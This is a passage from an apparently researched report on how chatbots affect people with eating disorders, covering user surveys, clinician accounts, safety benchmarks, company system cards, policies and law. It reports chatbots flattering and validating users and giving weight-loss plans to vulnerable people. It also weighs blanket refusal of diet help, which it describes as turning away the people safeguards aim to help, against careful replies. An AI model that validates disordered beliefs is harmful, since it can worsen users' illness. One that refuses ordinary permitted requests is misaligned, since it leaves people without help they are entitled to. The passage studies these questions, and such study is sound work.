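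The young people in the US survey were much more positive: 92% of users rated the advice as helpful. But the advice they rated was for ordinary sadness and stress as well as more serious problems, and two of the three answers they could choose were favourable. Two-thirds chose "somewhat helpful". McBain and colleagues also warn that the ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice.

User satisfaction is an especially poor measure of chatbot safety for people with eating disorders. A person with anorexia who asks for a strict diet and gets one may well rate the chatbot very helpful, and be annoyed with one that asks how they are feeling. Satisfaction ratings can't show much about safety unless the survey also records what the chatbot advised.

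### Who else knows

Of the US users, 63.3% had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Relatives often start the process that leads to treatment for an eating disorder, so treatment could be delayed if they don't know about these conversations. But the survey doesn't show that users were deliberately hiding anything, and many teenagers wouldn't tell their parents about a web search on the same subject either. Without a comparison with web searches, it is hard to say how much secrecy chatbots add.

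Therapists may not know that their clients use chatbots for mental health support. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots this way. Of the 42 who were in therapy or had been in the past, 35 hadn't told their therapist. This probably overstates how often clients keep their chatbot use from a therapist, because half of the 42 had finished therapy, some perhaps before they ever used a chatbot.

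The students' main reason for using chatbots was constant availability (63%), while 47% found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a person and a third valued the anonymity. Only 11% of JEM's users gave freedom from judgement as a reason, perhaps because those users were looking up information while the students mostly discussed personal problems.

More than two-thirds of the students said they rarely had such conversations with chatbots, none had them daily, and about four-fifths usually finished within 15 minutes. In the German clinic, 14% of respondents who reported how often they had used a chatbot in the previous three months had used one daily. Heavy use may be more common among people ill enough to seek treatment, though the two surveys asked about frequency in different ways.

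People seem to use chatbots alongside professional care as well as in place of it. In the US survey, use was higher among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health (27.7%). In the German clinic, chatbot use was similar among patients who had never had therapy (27%), had finished it (30%) or were currently in it (32%). Many users are therefore in contact with a professional who could ask about their chatbot use.

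### What clinicians report

Most psychologists say they have patients who use chatbots alongside therapy or instead of it, according to *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026).

Dr Christine Crawford told the Boston public radio station WBUR (2026) that she asks every patient about their use of AI and how it makes them feel. Many of her teenage and young adult patients use chatbots to draft text messages or prepare for conversations that make them anxious. She uses their answers to start a conversation in person. Her approach might suit a patient who feels ashamed of bingeing or defensive about a diet, though she wasn't speaking about eating disorders. WBUR also quotes a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* that advises clinicians to raise the subject with "curiosity rather than judgment".

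Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026) summarises a television interview with Dr Kaitlin Slaven, who works at the company's Baltimore centre. It describes children using chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach" and warns that their parents may have no idea. The summary calls this a new trend but gives no figures. Slaven's warning deserves attention because she works with such patients, but the company that published it sells treatment for eating disorders.

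In a Psychiatric Times commentary, Frances and Beaver explain how such coaching might arise without anyone designing it. Language models learn from scientific articles, but also from Reddit posts and diet-industry advertisements. Frances and Beaver argue that chatbots can become "unwitting collaborators" by validating what a patient already believes. Their explanation is plausible, but the commentary is an opinion piece and doesn't count cases.

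Clinicians' accounts can describe in detail how a patient used a chatbot and what the patient thought it was for. They are much less useful for judging whether the chatbot helped cause the illness, because clinics see people who became ill but not those who had similar chats and stayed well.

Chatbots are now so common that some people with eating disorders would have worrying chat histories even if chatbots did nothing to cause the illness. If 1,000 young Americans developed an eating disorder this year and used chatbots at the same rate as others their age, about 190 would have asked a chatbot for mental health advice at some point. Some of those conversations would probably include dieting or self-criticism because the illness was already developing. A parent who found such a conversation after the diagnosis might understandably blame the chatbot.

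A chatbot is more likely to have contributed to an eating disorder if the person began talking to it about dieting every night before they had any symptoms, rather than after. Even when the chats came first, the person might have become ill anyway, because dieting can be an early sign of the illness. Case reports would be more informative if they included the full conversation, the person's earlier symptoms and what else they were reading or watching at the time.

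### Diet plans and commercial coaches

The chatbots in Bilen's study wrote weight-loss plans for every invented teenager, but little is known about what real teenagers do with such plans. In Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, the public health researcher Rebecca Raeside points out that no teenager wrote the study's prompts, so chatbots might respond differently to real teenagers. The young people she works with know that chatbots have limits and often check the answers against other information, so someone who gets a bad plan won't necessarily follow it exactly. Bilen agrees that researchers need to find out how people use these plans and whether the plans change how they eat.

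Raeside's point is reassuring about teenagers in general, but less so about those at risk. None of the women who used WellnessBot questioned its harmful replies, even after a warning. A person with an eating disorder may also depart from a plan by making it stricter.

Commercial diet coaches and health modes in general-purpose chatbots are even harder to assess from surveys like these. People who use them would probably describe them as fitness or health products, so a question about mental health would miss most of these users. Some people don't separate the two uses, though. In the Belgian survey, which was about mental health support, 15 of the 276 members of the public said they used their chatbot for health or medical information.

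A diet-coaching chatbot could also carry a different risk from a general-purpose one, because it may hold a record of the user's weight and meals as well as their messages. That record might let it detect dangerous weight loss that a general-purpose chatbot couldn't, but it could equally make it better at holding someone to a harmful goal. The outcome depends on what the company has instructed the system to do when a user reaches the goal and sets a lower one.

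Tessa's diet advice was plainly wrong for people who had come to an eating-disorder charity for help. The same advice from a diet coach would seem normal and attract few complaints, which may be one reason so few cases are known.

### Pro-anorexia characters on Character.AI

Winecoff and Klyman write that chatbots explicitly designed to promote eating disorders have multiplied online, citing press reports including a 2024 investigation by the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré. The best-known examples were Character.AI characters that posed as weight-loss coaches or recovery guides.

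These reports show that the characters existed and gave dangerous replies, but not how many people with eating disorders used them or what happened to those who did. The usage surveys suggest that few adults who use chatbots for mental health support use Character.AI. Only three of the 349 people in the Belgian survey had used it for that purpose, while 309 had used ChatGPT. But the survey was about support, and someone looking for a weight-loss coach wouldn't necessarily have mentioned one.

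In late 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, amid wider concern about teenagers' safety on the platform. The ban probably reduced the risk to younger users who gave their real age, but it didn't apply to adults, and eating disorders often start in young adulthood.

The best-known lawsuits against Character.AI and other chatbot companies mainly concern suicide, delusions or overdose. They are not evidence that chatbots cause eating disorders, even where the alleged pattern of agreement and isolation sounds familiar from eating-disorder cases. A lawsuit about an eating disorder would begin as one side's account of events, but it could still help researchers if the court made the company hand over complete chat records. Those records might show when the symptoms appeared and how the chatbot responded.

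### Studies linking AI use to body image

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes two surveys on AI and how young people feel about their bodies. Among Mexican youth, those who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies, though the link was weaker where parents were more involved in their children's use of it. Among 600 Pakistani students, those who saw more AI-generated content had lower self-esteem and were less satisfied with their bodies.

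The Pakistani study measured exposure to AI-generated content, which students could see in a social media feed without opening a chatbot. Its findings may therefore reflect the influence of idealised images more than that of conversation. Both studies also measured body satisfaction, and many people who dislike their bodies never develop an eating disorder.

Both surveys measured AI use and body image at the same time, so neither can show which came first. Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies may turn to a chatbot for advice or reassurance, and that alone would produce the link. Something else, such as loneliness, could also lead teenagers both to spend more time with AI and to feel worse about their appearance.

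The Pakistani researchers found that social comparison statistically accounted for much of the link. This could mean that AI content led students to compare themselves with others, which then made them unhappy. That would fit what clinicians know about thinspiration. But students who already compare themselves with others a lot may seek out more of this content, and a survey at one point in time can't distinguish between the two explanations. The apparent benefit of parental involvement is uncertain too, because parents who take an interest in their child's use of AI probably help in other ways.

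Studies that follow people over time can better show which came first. In one study of Chinese adolescents described by Nagata and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. Distressed teenagers used AI mainly to escape their feelings or for company. If body image works the same way, much of the link in the Mexican study could come from unhappy teenagers turning to AI. But the Chinese study didn't measure eating disorders, and a chatbot that gives diet advice could have effects that general measures of dependence miss.

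Nagata and colleagues conclude that generative AI "may reinforce mechanisms" associated with the risk of eating disorders. That is a fair hypothesis, but these two surveys would have found much the same results if AI had no effect on body image. A more useful study would recruit teenagers before they had symptoms, record what they asked chatbots about food and their bodies, and measure their eating and body image every few months. It would also need to record their social media use, since the same teenagers are likely to see diet videos there.

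### People who say a chatbot helped

Some people credit a chatbot with starting their recovery. InsideOut Institute's *‘It gave me hope’* describes how Kelly took the first step towards recovering from an eating disorder after one session with ED ESSI, a chatbot for people waiting for treatment. The article calls it an AI session, though ED ESSI selects from prewritten replies. Gemma Sharp, who led the trial of ED ESSI and now owns and manages it, says people left waiting may get worse and become less likely to accept treatment when it is offered.

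Kelly's account is consistent with the trial's finding that ED ESSI users improved more than people who received information sheets. On its own, her account would be open to the same doubt as a report of harm, because she might have recovered anyway. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT would have helped her.

Some of the German patients described help from general-purpose chatbots, although their answers weren't specific to eating disorders. Of the 100 who answered the open question, thirteen had used a chatbot to learn about mental health conditions. Seven had used one to find support services, including a patient whose chatbot recommended seeing an experienced doctor. Others valued having something to talk to when nobody else was available. A few were wary of the replies, and one noticed that the chatbot "likes to validate whatever I said before".

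Reports of help are probably as incomplete as reports of harm. Someone who asks about guilt after meals, learns that it can be a sign of an eating disorder and sees a doctor has little reason to tell a journalist or mention the chatbot at the clinic. Diel and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask new patients why they use chatbots, how often, and whether the use includes dieting or replaces contact with other people. If clinics also asked whether a chatbot had encouraged the patient to come, they would learn about some of the benefits as well as the harms.

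## How the risk should be assessed

Researchers may need years to establish how much chatbots add to the risk of eating disorders. Companies release new models every few months, so they have to judge the risk mainly from tests. Many tests count only replies that openly encourage or help with self-harm, so a chatbot can pass them while giving a vulnerable person advice that worsens the illness.

### Why counting openly harmful replies is too little

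MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, develops standard tests for AI systems. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) puts eating disorders in a category called "Suicide & Self-Harm", together with self-injury and dangerous online challenges. A reply failed the test if it enabled, encouraged or endorsed intentional self-harm. The test didn't cover negative body image, body dissatisfaction or disordered eating that doesn't cause serious harm, such as fad diets.

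Winecoff and Klyman object that dieting and poor body image are both well-documented risk factors for eating disorders. They say the benchmark excludes all dieting advice, which slightly overstates the exclusion, because a diet that caused serious harm was still in scope. But whether a diet will cause serious harm depends on who follows it, so nobody can tell from a single reply, and a grader would probably have passed most ordinary diet advice.

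The benchmark did take vulnerable users into account. Its researchers built the prompts by inserting short phrases into templates, and they wrote 55 of the 90 phrases about suicide and self-harm for a vulnerable user. They avoided specialised terms so they could publish the phrases safely. That was sensible, but it also removed language that can reveal an eating disorder, such as the community vocabulary in the forum questions that Wang and colleagues used. The benchmark's researchers warned that their prompts might not resemble real use. They also tested only single replies, because a user's second message depends on the first reply and the possible conversations quickly become too many to grade automatically.

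The successor, *AILuminate* (2025), covers 12 categories of hazard and grades each chatbot from "Poor" to "Excellent". According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of which are kept private for the official test. The benchmark replaced "eating disorders" with the broader "disordered eating" and dropped the explicit exclusion of fad diets and body image. But disordered eating still counts only as intentional self-harm, and a reply may encourage a risky activity, such as smoking, if "self-harm is not the desired result". Someone with anorexia who restricts food to feel healthier or more in control doesn't see this as self-harm, so a grader could reasonably pass a reply that helped them restrict.

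Unintended harm could fall under another category, specialised advice, where *AILuminate* accepts medical advice as long as the reply includes a disclaimer. If graders treated a strict diet plan as medical advice, a closing line about seeing a doctor would be enough for it to pass. Wang and colleagues instead judged a reply by its likely effect on a vulnerable user, whatever its tone, and a disclaimer did not make harmful advice acceptable.

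The benchmark's designers acknowledge that it leaves out hazards that emerge over a long conversation and the cumulative effects of repeated use. They also distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Their categories are meant to identify hazardous content, not to estimate risk. An "Excellent" grade therefore can't show that a chatbot is safe for someone with an eating disorder, and a company that cited the grade as evidence of such safety would be misusing the benchmark.

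### What gets lost when eating disorders count as self-harm

The grouping is older than MLCommons' work. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), an early set of safety prompts, covered five areas of harm, one of which combined suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The subjects overlap, since suicide accounts for about a fifth of deaths among people with anorexia. But a combined score can hide poor handling of eating disorders. If a test had 80 prompts about suicide and self-harm and 20 about eating disorders, a chatbot could pass all 80, fail half the 20 and still score 90%.

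OpenAI and Anthropic now publish separate scores for eating disorders and self-harm, and both companies' models scored lower on eating disorders. The scores appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the main model scored 0.808 for eating disorders and 0.987 for self-harm on a test of replies to under-18s, where 1 would mean that every reply met the company's standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 95.7% of replies to risky requests about disordered eating were harmless, compared with 99.3% for suicide and self-harm. Each company wrote its own prompts, and the eating-disorder prompts may simply have been harder, but a combined score would have hidden the difference.

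Assessment methods designed for suicide can miss the signs of an eating disorder. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project in which psychiatric experts linked to Stanford graded replies about suicide and self-harm. Their method starts from the level of suicidal thinking in the user's message, but a person with anorexia who cheerfully asks for help reaching a lower weight might show none.

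The best reply to someone with an eating disorder may also differ from the best reply to someone who is suicidal. A person in immediate danger of suicide needs urgent human help, and a chatbot can give them a crisis line. A referral may also help someone who feels guilty after dinner, but they still have to decide whether to eat breakfast. Common Sense Media (2025) found that companies had concentrated on detecting suicidal thoughts and that chatbots' replies in this area had improved significantly, but it judged the chatbots unsafe for the full range of conditions that affect young people, including eating disorders.

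### What an adequate assessment would measure

An assessment should estimate how much disorder-relevant content a vulnerable person gets from a chatbot, and how much they would have got without it. The chatbot company already has most of the records it needs for the first estimate. With users' consent, it could measure the three parts of the exposure model described earlier, which are the number of food-related conversations, the number of replies read in each, and the share of those replies that clinicians consider unsafe.

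The results should show how exposure varies between people, because a company that reports only the average could miss those most in need of help. If 1,000 vulnerable users received 2,000 unsafe replies in a month, the average would be two each. But 20 of those users could have received 90 each, or 1,800 in total, while the other 980 shared the remaining 200.

Detecting rare failures requires grading many replies. To be fairly confident that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would need about 3,000 randomly chosen replies with no dangerous ones. An LLM judge could do some of the screening, but its errors would matter a lot at such low rates, so clinicians should also grade a random sample of the replies it passes. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which automated tools for detecting thinspiration routinely misread its sentiment, compared with experts' readings.

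Companies' scores for long conversations are hard to compare because companies count failures differently. OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that follow its policies, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaves appropriately throughout. If 98% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, 67% of 20-reply conversations will have no failures, so the same chatbot could score 98% by one method and 67% by the other. An assessment should report both scores, along with where in the conversation failures occur, to show whether the chatbot's behavior changes as the conversation continues.

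A chatbot's score on single requests can be a poor guide to how it behaves in long conversations. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm without the instructions it adds in its own app. The model gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single requests but behaved appropriately in only 60% of long conversations. The long conversations were probably harder, and one bad reply was enough to fail a whole conversation, so the gap doesn't prove that the model got worse as conversations went on. For disordered eating, Anthropic had its experts review long conversations but published no score, so readers of the system card can't tell whether there is a similar gap.

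Testers should send the same request as users who disclose an eating disorder, users who show only implicit signs of one, and users who show none. They should also vary the users' age, gender, race and body size, and include a worried parent. *Food Noise & False Safety* offers a useful design because it separates the user's context from the request, which helps show whether a chatbot is responding to the person or only to the question. The company should publish the result for the worst-served group as well as the average.

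To test memory and follow-up offers, a company could randomly assign people to four versions of the same chatbot, with both features, only memory, only follow-up offers, or neither. It would then compare how many replies about food and weight each group read over the next few weeks. The contents of the memory matter too, so testers should compare a stored weight-loss goal with a stored disclosure of an eating disorder. It would be safer to begin with simulated users and healthy adult volunteers, and to involve people with eating disorders only if clinicians could step in.

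To compare chatbots with search engines, clinicians could describe 100 typical situations, such as wanting to lose weight before a holiday or feeling guilty after a meal. Trained testers would use both a chatbot and a search engine for each one, with the same time limit and background story. They would record how long it took to reach anything harmful. Clinicians would grade everything the testers read, in plain text so that the layout didn't reveal the source. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their results, so the testers should note whether they read that answer or opened a page.

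This comparison would directly test whether chatbots make access easier, the part of the claim that existing studies haven't settled. It wouldn't show that people are exposed more often overall, because the testers, unlike real users, have a fixed number of needs.

Laboratory tests should also be checked against real use. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with simulated users who tried to provoke bad replies, it scored significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor (0.901 compared with 0.967). But in experiments with live users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the failures may have been too rare to show up in live use. OpenAI said it would investigate.

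Outside researchers can't easily repeat such checks because they lack the usage records, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI has an interest in stopping people who test its defences to break them, but a broad reading of that rule could also deter clinicians who want to send ChatGPT a set of questions about food. Companies could give vetted researchers permission in advance, ideally without keeping a right to veto what they publish.

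### The detection problem

A chatbot could treat vulnerable people differently if it could identify them. Suppose 10,000 people ask about food, and 500 of them are vulnerable. A fairly accurate detector that catches 90% of the vulnerable people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 450 vulnerable people and miss the other 50. It would also flag 475 people who are not vulnerable. Slightly more than half of the people flagged would therefore not be vulnerable, because the group asking about food contains so many more people who are not vulnerable.

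A chatbot could use such a detector to refuse the people it flags or to change its replies to them. It could also make its default replies safer for everyone, without a detector. To compare these options using invented figures, suppose that an ordinary reply is unsafe for a vulnerable person 20% of the time, a safer default reply 10% of the time, and a careful reply, written for someone who may be at risk, 5% of the time. Suppose also that the careful reply is noticeably less useful to 40% of people who aren't vulnerable, and the safer default reply to 5% of them.

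| Approach | Unsafe replies to vulnerable people | Vulnerable people refused | Other people refused or less well served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies for everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Refuse people who are flagged | 10 | 450 | 475 |
| Careful replies for people who are flagged | 33 | 0 | 190 |
| Safer default for everyone | 50 | 0 | 475 |
| Safer default, plus careful replies for people who are flagged | 28 | 0 | 641 |

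A test that counted only unsafe replies would rank refusing everyone first and refusing everyone who was flagged second. Both options turn away most of the people the safeguard is supposed to help. Replying carefully leads to more unsafe answers than refusing does, but it also gives those 450 vulnerable people some help.

The choice between careful replies and a safer default depends mainly on how well the detector identifies vulnerable people. With these figures, careful replies lead to fewer unsafe answers than the safer default only if the detector catches more than two-thirds of those people. If it caught 40%, careful replies alone would leave 70 unsafe answers, compared with 50 for the safer default alone and 40 for the two together.

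The 90% figure is probably too high. Models gave riskier answers when users hadn't disclosed an illness, and many people with ego-syntonic symptoms, which feel consistent with their own goals and values, wouldn't think they had anything to disclose. A detector may work well for people who know they are ill but poorly for those who don't. The best argument for a safer default is that it reaches people whom nobody has identified.

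The detector's errors would also build up over time. If each conversation had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of people who weren't vulnerable would be flagged at least once in ten conversations. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as athletes or people with diabetes who often ask about food. A chatbot with a memory should let a flag expire, or it could treat someone as ill for months because of one misread message.

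Since so many flags are wrong, a careful reply should also make sense to someone who isn't vulnerable. It could answer the question without giving personal targets, and ask what prompted the question. Telling a flagged person that they seem to have an eating disorder would be wrong about half the time in this example, and about 85% of the time if only 100 of the 10,000 people were vulnerable.

Anthropic has published some evidence that changing the reply can work. In its app, it tells Claude not to give exact numbers for food or nutrition if the user seems to have disordered eating habits. With the app's full instructions, the share of harmful replies to risky single requests fell from 4.3% to 0.6%, and the model still answered every harmless question in the test. Other instructions may have contributed to the drop, and Anthropic wrote and graded the test itself. The risky requests also included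 openly dangerous ones, which are much easier to recognise than an ordinary question about breakfast.

### The cases for caution and for access

Supporters of caution argue that a chatbot should decline to help with weight loss at all, because it can't reliably tell vulnerable users from healthy ones. They reason that a healthy person who is refused a diet plan loses a few minutes finding one elsewhere, while a vulnerable person who gets one could become seriously ill.

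If anyone can find a diet plan elsewhere in minutes, a chatbot's refusal to provide one may prevent little harm to vulnerable people, and could send them to a forum or feed with worse material. People who binge eat, people in recovery and worried relatives would also lose useful answers, much as excessive moderation on social media removed posts that people relied on for support. The case for caution is much stronger for requests that are dangerous for anyone, such as those for advice on severe restriction or help concealing symptoms, because healthy people lose almost nothing if the chatbot refuses such requests.

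Supporters of access point out that most people who ask about food aren't ill. They argue that adults have a right to public information about their own bodies, and that a company shouldn't guess at their mental health. Winecoff and Klyman partly agree. They think a light-touch approach can be justified where risks are limited, because free expression and access to information also matter, but they warn that it can underestimate the danger to vulnerable users.

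Unlike a leaflet on healthy eating, a chatbot can also calculate a new target each time the user sets a lower one, or offer to plan the next week. The appeal to adults' rights is also weaker when an illness has shaped what the person wants. But having an eating disorder doesn't make someone unable to decide what to read or whom to ask for help.

The hardest requests are for personal weight-loss plans and targets, which are useful to many people and risky for some. For now, a chatbot could reasonably explain general principles freely but give personal figures only after asking about the person's health and history with food. Some people would lie, so asking can't replace a safer default. The case for withholding personal figures would be weaker if the search comparison showed that the same person could get them just as quickly from a web page.

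### What AI companies now require and test

OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate disordered eating. They also prohibit promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors and shaming minors for their bodies. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as clarifying protections for children and teenagers. These rules clearly cover a person who builds a pro-anorexia "coach". They offer less guidance when someone with bulimia asks ChatGPT for a diet, because they govern what users do and don't set out how the chatbot should reply.

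OpenAI's policies could also make it harder for other companies to detect possible eating disorders. They bar customers from using OpenAI's services to classify people by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. A diet app that used an OpenAI model to flag users who might have an eating disorder could come close to breaking that rule, even if the only purpose was to protect them. OpenAI can grant exceptions to some of its restrictions case by case.

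OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* tells its models to take extra care with teenagers over body image, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The protections initially covered people who gave an age under 18 when they signed up, and accounts with parental controls. By August 2026, OpenAI was applying stricter limits on eating-disorder content to anyone it believed might be under 18. It has also written safety policies that outside developers can use in products for teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists "harmful body ideals and behaviors" among the subjects covered, and says OpenAI intended the policies as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety.

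The August system card was OpenAI's first with dedicated tests for under-18s. Eating disorders had the lowest score of the six categories, although it was 17 points higher than the previous model's 0.635 in June. OpenAI describes the new model as performing broadly comparably to earlier models, with no statistically significant differences. If even a rise that large could be due to chance, the test probably includes few conversations about eating disorders. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the score doesn't mean that one in five ordinary replies to teenagers is unsafe.

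The same system card has no separate eating-disorder score for adults, replies to images or long conversations. Leaving out adults is a serious omission because eating disorders often begin in young adulthood, and so is leaving out replies to photographs of users' bodies.

Anthropic's experts reported that the new model was more likely than its predecessor to judge a user's health from the shape or size of their body in photographs, though the instructions in Anthropic's app reduced this. But the new model was less likely to volunteer personal figures to people who described bingeing or purging, and less likely to promise that it would always be available. It still tended to calculate figures for people who described restricting food, usually to persuade them to eat more. A clinician might worry that someone with anorexia would use those figures to eat less.

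Anthropic limits its own app to adults. Other companies can build products on the same model without the instructions Anthropic gives it in the app, and Anthropic asks any that serve minors to add safeguards. A diet coach or companion chatbot built on the model may therefore be unsafe even if the app does well in safety tests.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy also treated disordered eating as a form of self-harm. It barred people from using Claude to facilitate or conceal disordered eating or compulsive exercise, or to criticise anyone's body shape or size. Under Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, the chatbot likewise should not give instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders. That rule would cover an openly dangerous request but probably not a request for an ordinary meal plan.

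### What the law requires

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder, or for behaviour associated with one, in the category it treats as most harmful to children. Social media services that children are likely to use must take proportionate steps to prevent them from encountering it. Search services have a weaker duty to minimise the risk.

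Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services that host users' posts or search the web, so it may not cover every chatbot. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in a November 2024 open letter that the Act applies when people can share chatbots they have made, or the text those chatbots produce, with other users. That would include a pro-anorexia character shared on a companion platform. A chatbot that searches several websites to answer a question can count as a search service. A private conversation with a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content with each other could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but the rules on eating-disorder content are mainly in the separate duties to protect children.

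Even where the Act applies, it covers much less than the experts' seven categories of risk. A chatbot that gave a 15-year-old a conventional weight-loss plan would not obviously be promoting an eating disorder. Regulators would need to consider who was asking and what had come earlier in the conversation, and that context is difficult to write into a legal definition of harmful content.

Australia has dealt with companion chatbots more directly. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. They require companies to protect children from chatbot content that promotes disordered eating, is sexual, or encourages suicide or self-harm. Like the UK law, the codes focus on harmful content and children, so they do little for an adult with anorexia who asks for ordinary diet advice.

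California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't name eating disorders, so an operator could reasonably focus on suicide. A stricter bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage disordered eating. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using such products at all.
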